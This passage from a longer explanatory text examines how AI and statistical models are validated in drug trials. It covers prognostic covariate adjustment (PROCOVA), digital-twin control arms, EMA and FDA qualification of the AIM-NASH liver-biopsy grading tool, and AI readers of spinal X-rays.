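Physicians and the ethics board should set the threshold in advance, as they should the limit on missed reactors, because a sponsor free to choose afterwards would pick 1% over 0.5%. The estimate is also uncertain. At the 1% threshold, the model's advantage over keeping everyone amounts to about five reactions per 2,000 participants. If it had missed 16 reactors instead of 10, which could happen by chance, it would have done worse than keeping everyone.

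Net benefit can also favor a model that fails the Drug A plan. This version of the model missed too many reactors to pass, yet at a 1% threshold it has a higher net benefit than the current practice of keeping everyone. The plan sets a firm limit on missed reactions, whereas under net benefit enough saved nights can make up for any number of them. A sponsor can use both by applying the limit first and then using net benefit to choose among the methods that meet it.

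### Prognostic scores inside a randomised trial

A model that helps estimate a drug's effect needs a different comparison. Suppose the next Drug A trial measures symptoms on a continuous scale, with higher scores for worse symptoms. Participants' final scores will vary widely for reasons unrelated to the drug, and this noise makes the drug's effect harder to see. Statisticians have long reduced the noise with analysis of covariance (ANCOVA), a regression that adjusts for baseline data such as age and initial severity. Prognostic covariate adjustment (PROCOVA) combines many baseline values into one prediction and uses that as the covariate.

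EMA's *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022) describes three steps. The sponsor trains a model on past patients to predict outcomes under the control treatment, uses the model's expected accuracy to plan the size of the trial, and adjusts for the model's score in the final analysis. In its simplest form, that analysis fits

*Y* = β₀ + τ*T* + β₁*S* + error,

where *Y* is a participant's final symptom score, *T* is 1 for Drug A and 0 for placebo, *S* is the prognostic score, and τ is the effect of the drug. If *S* and *Y* have a correlation of *r* within each arm, the variance of the estimated effect falls to 1 − *r*² times its unadjusted value. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls by 25%, and the trial needs about 25% fewer participants for the same precision.

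A bad score does little harm here because staff compute it from data collected before treatment, and randomisation makes it similar on average in the two arms. If every prediction is 5 points too high, the error is the same in both arms and cancels out. If the predictions are pure noise, the regression gives them a weight near zero.

That second safeguard depends on the regression estimating how much weight to give the predictions. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) explains that methods that use the predictions without estimating a weight can make the result less precise. Suppose the predicted and actual scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.3. Subtracting each participant's predicted score from the actual one would raise the variance by 40%, whereas ANCOVA with the same predictions would lower it by 9%.

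### Counting only the additional gain

The 1 − *r*² formula compares PROCOVA with no adjustment at all, which is rarely the real alternative. Suppose age and initial severity already explain 20% of the variation in symptom scores, and the AI score explains 28%. If the trial would need 1,000 participants without adjustment, ordinary ANCOVA reduces that to 800 and PROCOVA to 720. Using the AI score therefore saves 80 participants, or 10%, compared with ordinary ANCOVA. A sponsor who advertised a 28% saving would be crediting the AI with the 20% reduction that adjusting for age and initial severity already achieves.

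The company that developed PROCOVA gives the general formula. In its *Response to EMA Qualification Advice List of Issues Dated 2 December 2021*, Unlearn.AI (2021) writes *A* for the correlation of the ordinary covariates with the outcome and *B* for that of the prognostic score:

additional saving = 1 − (1 − *B*²) / (1 − *A*²).

Unlearn.AI also tells statisticians to measure *B* on patients whose data weren't used to train the model and who resemble those in the planned trial. It doesn't recommend the method without such data. Even with them, it advises multiplying *B* by about 0.95 if two or more separate datasets confirm it and by about 0.90 if only one does. In the example, multiplying *B* by 0.90 lowers *B*² from 0.28 to 0.227 and reduces the saving over a regression that explains 20% from 10% to about 3%. Applying the same discount to the ordinary covariates, which the company suggests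 considering when there are several, gives a saving of about 8%.

EMA accepts PROCOVA for the main analysis of Phase II and III trials with continuous outcomes. It agrees that the false-positive rate doesn't depend on the quality of the prognostic model, but it doesn't endorse any way of building that model, and it requires sponsors to justify the advantage over ordinary covariates. It also notes that PROCOVA fixes the weights inside its prognostic score in advance, while ordinary ANCOVA fits its weights to the trial's own participants. If those participants differ from the historical ones, a simple regression could perform better.

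The opinion doesn't cover outcomes such as hospital admission or survival, although adjustment can help with those too. *Improving Power in Randomized Controlled Trials with Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2026) trained a score on the control arm of one cancer trial and applied it to another. Adjusting for the score reduced the variance of the estimated effect on survival by 17.6%, and by 14.2% in a genetic subgroup. The score was the only covariate, so these figures don't show how much of the reduction ordinary covariates would have provided.

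### The Alzheimer's evidence

The most cited test of PROCOVA on a drug trial has the same limitation. *Assessment of AI‐generated digital twin (DT) methodology on reduction of treatment effect variance* (Wang, Florian and colleagues, 2025) used data from AWARE, a completed trial in which 453 people with early Alzheimer's disease received placebo or one of three doses of the antibody tilavonemab for 96 weeks. Unlearn.AI's model predicted how each participant would decline on placebo. The team came from Unlearn.AI and AbbVie, the trial's sponsor.

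The predictions correlated with the change on two clinical scales, at 0.360 and 0.305. Squaring these correlations gives 13% and 9%, close to the roughly 11% fall in residual variance that Wang and colleagues report for both scales. They estimate that a similar trial could enrol 5% to 10% fewer people. A fuller analysis later that year put the fall in variance at 9% to 15%, according to Yang, Gamalo and Fu (2025) in *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML*. They add that the model was trained on data from 6,736 people in earlier studies.

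The 11% saving is relative to an analysis with no adjustment. If age and initial severity alone explained 5% of the variation, the additional saving would be about 8% on the first scale and 5% on the second. A simpler method might also have done as well. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care* notes that an independent team achieved comparable savings with a nearest-neighbour method, which predicts a patient's course from the most similar past patients. According to the review, this suggests that the gain comes from ordinary prognostic information rather than the realism of the twins.

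Companies can make the same result sound larger by expressing it as a share of the control arm. In an interview with NeurologyLive, Unlearn.AI gave figures for the AbbVie trial as reductions of up to 15% in the whole sample or up to 26% in the control arm. In a trial with two equal arms, a 15% fall in variance would allow the sponsor to drop 26% of the control patients, or 13% of all participants, and keep the same precision.

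European regulators have doubts about using even a real gain in precision to shrink trials. Regulatory statisticians at a May 2026 meeting said they had seen few submissions with combined scores of this kind, according to minutes published by EFSPI (2026), a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry. They find such scores hard to interpret and worry that each company will use its own. Some question whether covariates should be used to reduce sample sizes at all, because a trial also needs enough people to detect side effects and study subgroups. The industry's statisticians replied that a score used only to improve precision may not need to be interpretable, and that other ways to shrink a trial, such as narrowing its entry criteria, may do more scientific harm.

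### Twins that replace control patients

A digital twin can also take the place of a control patient. In *Digital Twins for Clinical Development* (Yang, 2026), a statistician at AbbVie distinguishes augmentation, in which twins supplement a smaller control arm, from replacement, in which the trial has no control arm of its own. In both cases, the twins' predictions enter the comparison as if they were outcomes, so their average error goes directly into the estimated effect:

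error in the effect = share of control information from twins × average error of the twins.

Suppose Drug A has no effect on symptoms, and the twins' predicted placebo scores are 1 point too high. If these predictions supply half the control information, the drug will seem to lower symptoms by 0.5 points. If they replace the whole control arm, it will seem to lower symptoms by 1 point. If the predictions were used as a covariate instead, they would cause no error, because they would be 1 point too high in both arms.

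Adding participants and twins makes a false positive more likely. If 500 people on Drug A are compared with 250 real control patients and 250 twins, and the standard deviation is 5 points in every group, the trial has about a 35% chance of finding a statistically significant benefit from the useless drug. With ten times as many people and twins, the chance is nearly 100%, because the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value.

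Dataset shift can make digital twins' predictions wrong by a point even if the model was accurate on past patients. This could happen, for example, if the new trial's staff score symptoms more strictly. The sponsor may notice the difference by comparing the twins with real control patients, if the trial still has some. Yang points out that without any, the trial's own data can't reveal the bias.

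### Tests against real control arms

Researchers can test a substitute for a control arm by discarding the real arm and checking whether the substitute leads to the same result. The most impressive match comes from SORAML, a trial that randomised people with acute myeloid leukaemia to the drug sorafenib or placebo on top of standard treatment. According to Yang and colleagues, Kakularam and colleagues adapted a tabular foundation model to data from 1,377 patients in earlier trials and a registry, then matched generated patients to the 134 SORAML patients who had received sorafenib.

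| Control arm | Hazard ratio for sorafenib | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Real placebo patients | 0.64 | 0.47 to 0.87 |
| AI-generated patients | 0.66 | 0.48 to 0.90 |

Two real control arms of this size would usually differ by more than that, so the closeness is partly luck. The second interval also leaves out the uncertainty of the generating model. As with SyncTwin, the team could check its result only because it already had a randomised trial's result to compare it with.

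Longer-term survival is harder to reproduce. *Synthetic data as external control arms in scarce single-arm clinical trials* used three generators to create substitutes for the chemotherapy arm of a cancer trial. With the two better generators, survival closely matched that of the real patients for about 25 months, then tended to diverge. This divergence could affect a trial that measured survival at four years, though it might not affect one with a two-year endpoint.

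Using a trial's own early participants to generate the rest of its control arm doesn't avoid the problem. In *Evaluating virtual-control-augmented trials for reproducing treatment effects from original RCTs*, Fernandes, Porcher and colleagues (2025) pretended that the international trial of aspirin after stroke and the trial of alteplase had stopped recruiting control patients early. They trained two standard generators on the control patients recruited by that point and filled the remaining places with virtual ones.

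In the full aspirin trial, treated patients' risk of death or dependency was 1.2 percentage points lower than that of controls. When virtual patients replaced the last 90% of controls, it was 0.4 points higher, and when they replaced only the last half, it was 2.1 points lower. The treatment effect wasn't statistically significant in either original trial, but it was in every version where virtual patients replaced the last half of the controls.

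The generators had reproduced the patients they were trained on, including any chance peculiarities. If the first half of a control arm happens to do badly, the virtual half will do badly too, and the analysis will treat this as further evidence of poor outcomes. Fernandes and colleagues also trained the generators on randomly drawn control patients, to check that changes during recruitment weren't the only cause. Up to 64% of the resulting estimates were still significant. Both trials' original results were fairly close to significance, so small errors could make them significant. Generators also trained on outside data might do better.

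External controls can also be real people, and their reliability depends on how closely their records fit the trial. Yang and colleagues report that in RCT-DUPLICATE, the programme that emulated 32 trials using insurance claims, the correlation between the emulations' results and the trials' results was 0.93 for the 16 trials it could emulate closely and 0.53 for the other 16.

A hybrid design keeps the randomised arms and adds outside patients under a rule that limits their influence. Yang and colleagues cite the DEVOTE trial, which compared two insulins in 7,637 people with type 2 diabetes. Van der Laan and colleagues added patients from an insurance database to both arms. Pooling everyone reversed the direction of the trial's two-year result. A method that uses the randomised data to estimate and correct the bias from the outside patients gave a more believable answer. At 18 months, the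 estimated difference in major cardiovascular events was −0.65 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.29 to −0.001), compared with −0.70 (−1.89 to 0.48) from the trial alone. The corrected estimate's interval is about half as wide and just excludes zero. But the researchers chose the analysis after the trial, and the interval at two years included zero.

### What each side accepts

The advocates' case is strongest where patients are scarce. In *Next-generation synthetic trials in hematology with generative artificial intelligence*, Eckardt, Bornhäuser and Middeke (2026) argue that genetic testing has split blood cancers into such small groups that trials compete for the same patients, and that a patient in one trial's control arm can't test another trial's new drug. Their group also carried out the SORAML test. Van der Schaar and colleagues would still keep a minimum number of real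 control patients alongside the twins. In their 2026 revision, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues support at most "carefully justified hybrid-control augmentation" for confirmatory trials.

Unlearn.AI sells digital twins but disputes that they can replace patients. *Synthetic Control Groups Don't Work*, a post on its blog, argues that comparisons with synthetic control groups rest on special knowledge about the patients that nobody can verify. The company has a commercial interest in the alternative, PROCOVA, but the argument is consistent with what independent statisticians say.

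Yang and colleagues propose that, when a randomised trial is feasible, an analysis should count as primary evidence only if it keeps a randomised comparison and the researchers stated its key assumption in advance in a form that others can probe. PROCOVA can meet both conditions, but the SORAML test meets neither, so they class it as exploratory despite its accurate result. They make an exception for rare or severe diseases in which randomisation is impossible or unethical. For these diseases, external controls can supply primary evidence if doctors know the natural course of the disease well and the drug's effect is too large for bias to explain.

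Yang and colleagues cite a review of selected fields of medicine that found 45 FDA approvals between 2000 and 2019 that relied on external controls, 80% of them for rare diseases. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery and Development*, the FDA's 2023 guidance on covariates leaves room for a locked prognostic score that the sponsor specifies before unblinding.

Eckardt and colleagues write that no regulatory framework exists yet for trials with AI-generated control arms. They want one because a sponsor could generate many control groups and keep the one that makes its drug look best. They propose that an independent third party generate the group and withhold it from the sponsor and investigators until they have finished collecting data on the treated patients.

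## Comparison with human readers in scoring trial endpoints

A model that scores an endpoint is usually compared with a person, such as a pathologist grading biopsies or a radiologist scoring X-rays. Two experts often give the same image different scores, and a model may well be more consistent than the experts are. Showing that it is more accurate is harder, because the reference standard is usually the judgement of other experts.

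### How reader disagreement weakens a trial

Metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH) is a liver disease in which a build-up of fat leads to inflammation and scarring. Doctors called it NASH until 2023. In MASH trials, a pathologist examines a small sample of liver and grades four features:

- steatosis, or fat, from 0 to 3
- lobular inflammation, from 0 to 3
- ballooning, the swelling of damaged liver cells, from 0 to 2
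- fibrosis, or scarring, from 0 to 4, where 4 is cirrhosis

The grades for steatosis, lobular inflammation and ballooning add up to an activity score from 0 to 8. These grades and the fibrosis stage usually determine who may enter the trial and whether the drug is judged to have worked. Yet according to EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025), a study of 678 biopsies by Davison and colleagues found that pairs of pathologists gave the same fibrosis stage only 51% of the time. They agreed on 60% to 63% of biopsies for the other three features.

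Suppose Drug A treats MASH, and 40% of patients who take it truly improve, compared with 20% on placebo. The pathologist recognises 80% of real improvements but also sees improvement in 15% of the patients who haven't improved. On average, the trial will record improvement in 41% of the Drug A arm (0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.15) and 28% of the placebo arm (0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.15). In general,

recorded difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

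Here a 20-point benefit shrinks to 13 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level, the number of patients in each arm is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the recorded rates of improvement. With perfect reading, the trial needs 79 patients per arm. With this pathologist it needs 206. A sponsor who ignored the errors and enrolled 79 would have only about a 41% chance of detecting the benefit.

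Scoring errors at enrolment can make patients appear to improve when they haven't. Many MASH trials require an activity score of at least 4, with at least 1 point for each of its three features. When ballooning is borderline, a pathologist who knows the entry criteria may lean towards scoring it 1. If that admits a patient with no ballooning, an accurate score of 0 a year later will look like an improvement, even if the patient took placebo.

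### AIM-NASH and its context of use

AIM-NASH, an AI tool from the Boston company PathAI, grades all four features from digital images of biopsy slides. One set of neural networks marks the features on the image. PathAI trained these networks largely on 116,346 annotations by 76 pathologists. A second set, trained on grades from ten pathologists, turns the marked areas into grades. During training, the second set also estimates how far each of the ten tends to grade high or low, and it leaves these tendencies out when it grades a new biopsy. This removes differences between the ten pathologists but not a tendency they all share.

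EMA reviewed the tool through its qualification procedure, in which the agency decides whether drug developers may rely on a method for a stated purpose. It sent PathAI 39 questions in October 2023, which the company answered in its *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response* (2023). EMA sent seven more in January 2024, and PathAI answered them in a second document with the same title.

The context of use was the first item on both lists. PathAI had described the tool as an aid to "the pathologist". EMA asked which pathologist would use it, and for which trial decisions. It found the company's first revision unsatisfactory and wrote its own version, which PathAI accepted. Under this version, a single central pathologist uses the tool to decide who may enter Phase II and III MASH trials and to score biopsy-based outcomes. The pathologist first checks that the sample is good enough and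 looks for signs of other disease, then accepts or rejects each of the tool's four grades.

The statement also restricts the tool to slides from one scanner model, the Aperio AT2, because PathAI had tested it only on that model. The company had shown in a study of 159 cases that scanning itself did little to reduce the accuracy of pathologists' diagnoses. They agreed with those of an expert panel about equally often whether the pathologists viewed Aperio scans (0.743) or the original glass slides (0.745).

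### Tests of the tool without a pathologist

PathAI first compared the tool with three pathologists on 632 biopsies from a trial not used for training, without specifying a pass mark beforehand. It did specify one for a second comparison, on about 230 biopsies from two other trials not used for training. It measured agreement with a weighted kappa that counts an error of two grades as twice as bad as an error of one. In the second comparison, the tool's kappa with a consensus of three pathologists ranged from 0.49 for ballooning to 0.70 for fibrosis. Between pairs of pathologists, kappa was 0.39 for ballooning and 0.65 for fibrosis. Comparing these figures favours the tool, because a consensus contains less random error than one person's reading, so almost any reader will agree more with a consensus than with a single pathologist.

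The next study was fairer because it compared both the tool and individual pathologists with the same panel. It used 607 biopsies from three other trials. Two experts graded each biopsy, and a third settled disagreements. The tool would count as non-inferior if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference in kappa lay above −0.1. PathAI defended this margin as half the width of the bands statisticians usually use to classify kappa values, such as 0.4 to 0.6 for "moderate" agreement. The margin is generous for features on which pathologists agree poorly with the panel, since a loss of 0.1 from a kappa of 0.3 is a third of their agreement.

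The tool was clearly better than individual pathologists on ballooning (0.60 against 0.43) and non-inferior on lobular inflammation (0.41 against 0.40) and fibrosis (0.65 against 0.63). On steatosis it scored 0.68 against 0.72, and the interval for the difference extended to −0.095, so it only just met the test for non-inferiority. EMA asked what would happen if the analysis included the slides that some readers had been unable to grade. When PathAI filled in the missing grades in the way most favourable to the pathologists, the tool narrowly failed the test on steatosis, with a p-value of 0.052.

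PathAI also scanned about 145 slides repeatedly and counted how often the tool gave the same grade.

| Feature | Same site, three different days | Three different sites | Two pathologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 93% | 86% | 70% |
| Lobular inflammation | 96% | 85% | 45% |
| Ballooning | 96% | 91% | 56% |
| Fibrosis | 93% | 87% | 62% |

PathAI aimed to show agreement above 85%. It met this goal for all four features when one site repeated the scans, but only for ballooning when three sites did, because the confidence intervals for the other three features extended below 85%. All three sites used the same scanner model, so even the approved equipment produces some disagreement. EMA asked whether this failure had changed the operating instructions. PathAI replied that some slides were up to five years old and that in a real trial the pathologist could order a new scan. It also suggested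 that laboratories check their scanners with a set of control slides. EMA accepted this and advised sponsors to standardise staining and scanning.

The tool still varied much less than the pathologists did. But the last column compares different people, while the others compare the tool with itself, and a consistent tool can still be wrong.

A separate study tested the overlays, coloured areas that show the pathologist where the tool has found each feature. Three pathologists examined 160 small image frames per feature. PathAI required the lower confidence limit for the rate of correct highlighting to exceed 85%. Steatosis, inflammation and fibrosis passed, with rates of 94% to 97%. Ballooning had a rate of 87% but failed because its lower limit was 83%.

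One of the three pathologists caused most of the shortfall, with a rate of 72% compared with 96% and 94% for the other two. This pathologist counted some cells as ballooned that neither the others nor the tool did. Nobody can be certain who was right. PathAI cites a study in which experts marked about a hundred possibly ballooned cells on one slide and agreed unanimously on only one. EMA concluded that the overlay study had formally failed, but accepted the overlays because they only guide the pathologist's eye. Pathologists in the later clinical study rated them useful or very useful in 35% to 44% of cases, depending on the feature.

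### Assisted and unassisted pathologists

The main study tested the tool as trials would use it. It included 1,501 biopsies from three trials of different drugs. Six expert pathologists worked with the tool, eight others read the slides without it, and expert panels again supplied the reference standard. *Clinical validation of an AI-based pathology tool* (2024), published in *Nature Medicine*, also reports the results. The table gives each method's agreement with the panels, measured by weighted kappa.

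| Feature | Unassisted pathologist | Assisted pathologist | Difference (95% confidence interval) | Tool alone | Consensus of three unassisted pathologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.00 (−0.03 to 0.04) | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.12 (0.07 to 0.17) | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Ballooning | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.15 (0.10 to 0.19) | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Fibrosis | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.01 (−0.03 to 0.04) | 0.64 | 0.72 |

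AI-assisted pathologists were better than unassisted pathologists at scoring inflammation and ballooning, the features on which readers disagree most. They were only non-inferior on steatosis and fibrosis, where the EMA saw practically no gain.

The tool's advantage on inflammation is less secure than it looks, because almost all of it comes from a fall in the pathologists' kappa, the measure PathAI had chosen in advance. In the earlier study, unassisted pathologists had a kappa of 0.40 on this feature, and the tool had 0.41. In the new study, the tool's kappa hardly changed, while the pathologists' fell to 0.30. When EMA raised this, PathAI answered with the share of exact matches, which rose from 57% to 63.5% for the tool (here with a pathologist's review) and fell only from 56% to 54% for the pathologists. EMA accepted the answer.

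EMA's most important objection was that PathAI had compared the tool with a lone reader, although in many trials the tool and one pathologist would replace a panel. PathAI therefore ran a new analysis, shown in the last column of the table. For each biopsy it took the grade on which at least two of three unassisted pathologists agreed, or the middle grade if all three differed. This consensus matched the reference panel better than the assisted pathologists did on every feature except ballooning. The assisted pathologists fell short by at most 0.07, which was within the 0.1 margin, so the tool still passed. A sponsor who adopts it would therefore need two fewer readers per biopsy but might lose a little accuracy on fibrosis, often the most important of the four features.

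The agency also asked for evidence that the pathologist's supervision was useful, since the tool scored about as well alone. PathAI defended the supervision as a safeguard against problems the studies hadn't included, such as a drug that changes tissue in a new way. The rules otherwise give the pathologist little influence. If the pathologist's grade differs from the tool's by one, the tool's grade stands, and if it differs by two or more, the slide goes to a second pathologist. In the study, differences of one grade occurred in 15% to 22% of cases, and larger ones in fewer than 2%. Assisted pathologists agreed almost perfectly with each other, with kappas of 0.91 to 1, but the rule produces much of that agreement. EMA advises sponsors to check whether a drug's effect changes when they use the tool's own grades for the rejected slides.

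### Early fibrosis and the trial endpoint

Assisted pathologists were weak at recognising stage 1 fibrosis, which the overall kappa does not show. In its second list, EMA asked for results by stage, and PathAI reported that assisted pathologists recognised only 35% of the 170 biopsies that the panel had placed at stage 1, against 60% for unassisted pathologists. Assisted readers moved 34 of these biopsies down to stage 0 and 77 up to stage 2 or 3. They were better than unassisted readers at recognising stage 3 (79% against 67%), but also more likely to assign it wrongly. Only 8% of the fibrosis images used to train the feature detectors were known to be stage 0 or 1, because trials seldom enrol patients at those stages.

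Many trials admit only patients with stage 2 or 3 fibrosis, so these errors could let in patients with milder disease. They could also affect the endpoint, which often requires fibrosis to fall by at least one stage. PathAI checked the effect on this endpoint in about 340 patients who had biopsies at two time points. The panel found improvement in 21.2% of patients, compared with 24.4% for assisted pathologists and an average of 24.4% for unassisted pathologists. The company concluded that the tool had no noticeable effect on response rates.

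However, readers can count similar numbers of improved patients while disagreeing about which patients improved. Assisted pathologists and the panel agreed on whether a patient had improved 77.7% of the time. Labelling every patient as not improved would have matched the panel 78.8% of the time. The published rates imply that assisted pathologists recognised only about 55% of the patients whom the panel judged to have improved. Unassisted pathologists did about as badly, with 79.2% agreement, so the tool isn't the main cause. Change is harder to measure than a single grade because errors in either biopsy affect it. The analysis also pooled treated and placebo patients, so it can't show whether the tool would preserve the difference between the two groups.

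### What the two agencies approved

EMA's committee for human medicines adopted the qualification opinion on 27 February 2025. It covers only the locked version of the tool, and sponsors must document any later changes when they apply to market a drug. The agreed use doesn't include judging whether a patient has progressed to cirrhosis, the final endpoint in some trials. All the validation data came from the United States, and EMA recommended that future studies include pathologists from other regions.

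FDA (2025) followed on 8 December, announcing that it had qualified AIM-NASH, the first AI tool to pass through its programme for drug development tools. PathAI had submitted its first letter of intent in April 2020. The terms resemble EMA's. Pathologists must review both the whole slide and the tool's output before they accept or reject the grades, and they remain responsible for the interpretation, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA cleared 1st AI tool for liver disease trials*. Reuters reported that any drug development programme may now use the tool within the qualified context of use. The product is now called AIM-MASH AI Assist, according to MLO's *PathAI's AIM-MASH AI Assist achieves FDA qualification for MASH clinical trials* (2025).

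### AI as an independent or supporting reader

AIM-NASH generates a grade, and a pathologist reviews it. A person can instead read first, with the model used to decide whether a second reader is needed. Chen, Ohlssen and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *The Framework That Survives Bad Models*, using spinal X-rays from two Novartis trials of secukinumab, a drug for inflammatory disease of the spine. Readers score 24 corners of the vertebrae, each from 0 to 3, and the endpoint is the change in total score over two years.

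The Novartis team compared three arrangements. In the standard one, two people read every patient's images, and an arbitrator steps in if their scores differ too much. With AI as an independent reader, the model replaces the second person, and its score counts towards the final result. With AI as a supporting reader, the model only checks the first person's score, and its own score never counts towards the result. The person's score stands if the two agree; otherwise, a second person reads the images. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the reported percentages, counting the first person's reading as 1.

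| Arrangement | Patients needing a second person | Patients needing arbitration | Human readings per patient | Cost if arbitration costs three readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 100% | 49% | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| AI as independent reader | 0% | 60% | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| AI as supporting reader | 60% | 39% | 2.0 | 2.8 |

The model's balanced accuracy over the four possible scores was a mediocre 65%, compared with 25% for guessing. Even so, each of the three arrangements gave an average total of about 10 points in MEASURE 1, the trial whose images the team had used to develop the model.

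The team then substituted two deliberately poor models to learn how much damage a failed model could do. One gave each corner a random score, and the other gave every corner a 0. The average total nearly doubled to 18.9 when the random model was an independent reader, but stayed close to the human result when it was a supporting reader. In the supporting role, the model disagreed with the first human reader so often that a second person read nearly everything, which protected the data but eliminated the reduction in human work.

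The model that always answers 0 poses a different risk because it agrees with any reader who sees no damage. If the first reader overlooks damage, no second person checks the reading. This model did little harm to the average because about 81% of corners in MEASURE 1 were normal. In the worst case, a supporting reader leaves the trial with one human reading per patient. A sponsor could limit that risk by having a second person read a random sample of the cases where the model and the first reader agree.

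The second trial, PREVENT, enrolled people with much milder disease, more than 90% of whom had a total score of zero. Using the model as an independent reader raised the average starting score in the treated arm from 0.78 to 1.18 and made the score changes over two years far noisier.

| Arrangement in PREVENT | Average change on secukinumab (standard deviation) | Average change in control arm (standard deviation) |
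|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.03 (0.53) | 0.09 (0.46) |
| AI as independent reader | 0.09 (1.51) | −0.10 (1.41) |
| AI as supporting reader | 0.01 (0.72) | 0.07 (0.48) |

The sample size that a trial needs is proportional to the variance, the square of the standard deviation. A trial that relied on the independent reader would therefore need nearly nine times as many patients as one with two human readers. The supporting reader added much less noise but would still require about 50% more patients, which could cost more than the readings it saves. In MEASURE 1, the corresponding increase was only about 1%.

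Chen and colleagues stress that every arrangement led to the same conclusion as the original trials. This agreement is weak evidence, because neither trial had found a significant difference between its arms on this endpoint. Noise tends to hide differences, so even a bad reader would usually reproduce a finding of no difference. A stricter test would use a trial in which the drug clearly slowed the damage and check whether each arrangement detected that effect.

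### Judging a model by the people it should improve on

If experts are unreliable, a model's agreement with them doesn't establish how accurate it is. Suppose a panel judges ballooning correctly, as present or absent, in 85% of biopsies. A perfect model would agree with the panel on 85%. A pathologist who makes all of the panel's mistakes and misjudges another 5% of biopsies would be right in only 80%, but would agree with the panel on 95%. A study that used the panel as its reference standard would rank this pathologist above the perfect model.

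A panel can't correct mistakes that its members share, and two panels can disagree. In a study by Sanyal and colleagues, two panels of three experts graded the same 100 biopsies. The weighted kappa between the panels was 0.83 for steatosis, 0.71 for fibrosis, 0.51 for ballooning and 0.46 for inflammation. These figures are a more realistic target for a model than perfect agreement, a kappa of 1. AIM-NASH's 0.42 for inflammation is close to what a second panel might achieve, but its results for steatosis and fibrosis leave more room for improvement. These comparisons are approximate because AIM-NASH was tested on different biopsies.

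Kappa values from different studies are comparable only if they were calculated with the same weights. EMA was concerned that earlier studies had reported values of 0.75 to 0.84 for fibrosis, well above the tool's 0.65. PathAI first stated that those studies had used linear weights, as its own had. In its second reply, it corrected this and said they had used quadratic weights, which tend to give higher values. On Sanyal and colleagues' biopsies, switching from linear to quadratic weights raises kappa for fibrosis from 0.71 to 0.82. EMA's final opinion still contains the uncorrected statement, so it makes the tool look worse against those studies than it should.

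Repeat readings show how much of the disagreement between readers is noise. If pathologists grade the same slides again some weeks later, without seeing their first grades, differences between each pathologist's two grades can't come from differences in training or taste. EMA said it would have liked PathAI to measure this variation on glass slides within its own study of scanned images, instead of relying on published figures, but PathAI considered it unnecessary. Averaging several readings reduces noise. If the errors are independent, the average of four readings has a quarter of the error variance of a single reading. Averaging doesn't correct a consistent mistake, however, and AIM-NASH gives the same image the same grade every time, so running it again would never correct its errors at stage 1.

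Randomised trials allow a test of readers that doesn't depend on a panel. If readers don't know who took the drug, their errors will usually shrink the difference between the arms, as in the Drug A calculation. If the drug works, a better reader should therefore find a larger difference on average. EMA reports a reanalysis of a Phase II trial of resmetirom, a MASH drug that later succeeded in Phase III.

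| Reader | Activity score fell by at least 2 points: drug, placebo (difference) | Disease resolved without worse fibrosis: drug, placebo (difference) |
|---|---|---|
| AIM-NASH alone | 41%, 19% (22 points) | 26%, 7% (19 points) |
| Central pathologist | 56%, 26% (30 points) | 25%, 6% (19 points) |
| Second pathologist | 42%, 19% (23 points) | 21%, 3% (18 points) |

The tool separated the arms about as well as the second pathologist and, on the first endpoint, less well than the central pathologist. The trial was small, so these differences are uncertain, but they don't suggest that the tool is more sensitive than the pathologists. In a trial of another drug, pegbelfermin, only the tool's scores showed a statistically significant effect. Without other evidence that pegbelfermin works, this could be a benefit that the pathologists missed or a false positive.

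The strongest remedy is to compare the scores with what later happens to patients. *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials* found that continuous scores from AIM-MASH predicted progression-free survival in patients with stage 3 or stage 4 fibrosis. This is evidence that the tool measures something medically important, though EMA's context of use specifies whole grades, which are coarser than these scores. To show that the tool improves on pathologists, researchers would need to compare its predictions with those from pathologists' grades of the same biopsies. The outcome should also be one that doesn't depend on a biopsy reading, such as liver failure or death. To support using the scores as a trial endpoint, researchers would also need to show that patients whose scores improve on a drug later have fewer of these events.

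## Testing the model in a running trial

The tests above use records, scans and slides that trials had already collected. In a running trial, inputs can arrive late. The Drug A file may date a participant's potassium value to the day of the first dose without showing that the result came back two hours after the participant took the drug. A test on the file would use that value, but the live model would not have it in time.

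Staff may also behave differently once the model is running. Nurses who know that a symptom score affects who goes home may record it more carefully, or enter a slightly lower score for a participant who badly wants to leave.

The model's output can also change the outcomes that researchers later use to judge it. In the early Drug A test, the model gave a high rating to 90 of the 100 reactors and to 380 non-reactors. Suppose a running trial has the same numbers, but staff give everyone rated high a preventive medicine, which stops 60 of the 90 reactions. Only 40 reactions remain, 30 of them in people rated high. The model's measured sensitivity falls from 90% to 75% and its positive predictive value from 19% to 6%, although its predictions are as good as before.

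*Adaptive validation strategies for real-world clinical artificial intelligence* (2025) warns that technical measures often fail to predict a tool's clinical impact. Villa, Eadie and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based augmentation of oncology clinical trials*, call for rigorous prospective validation. Sponsors can validate a model prospectively in stages, giving it more influence over the trial at each stage.

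| Design | What it can show | Unit of randomisation | Typical endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Whether inputs arrive in time and predictions are still accurate | None | Share of predictions made on time; sensitivity; calibration |
| Early supervised use | How staff use the output and what goes wrong | Usually none | Overrides and errors |
| Randomised comparison by patient | Whether using the model changes a result | Patient | Time to eligibility; deaths |
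| Randomised comparison by clinician or site | The same, when clinicians can't switch between using the model and ignoring it | Clinician or hospital | Treatment failures; quality of care |

### Silent running

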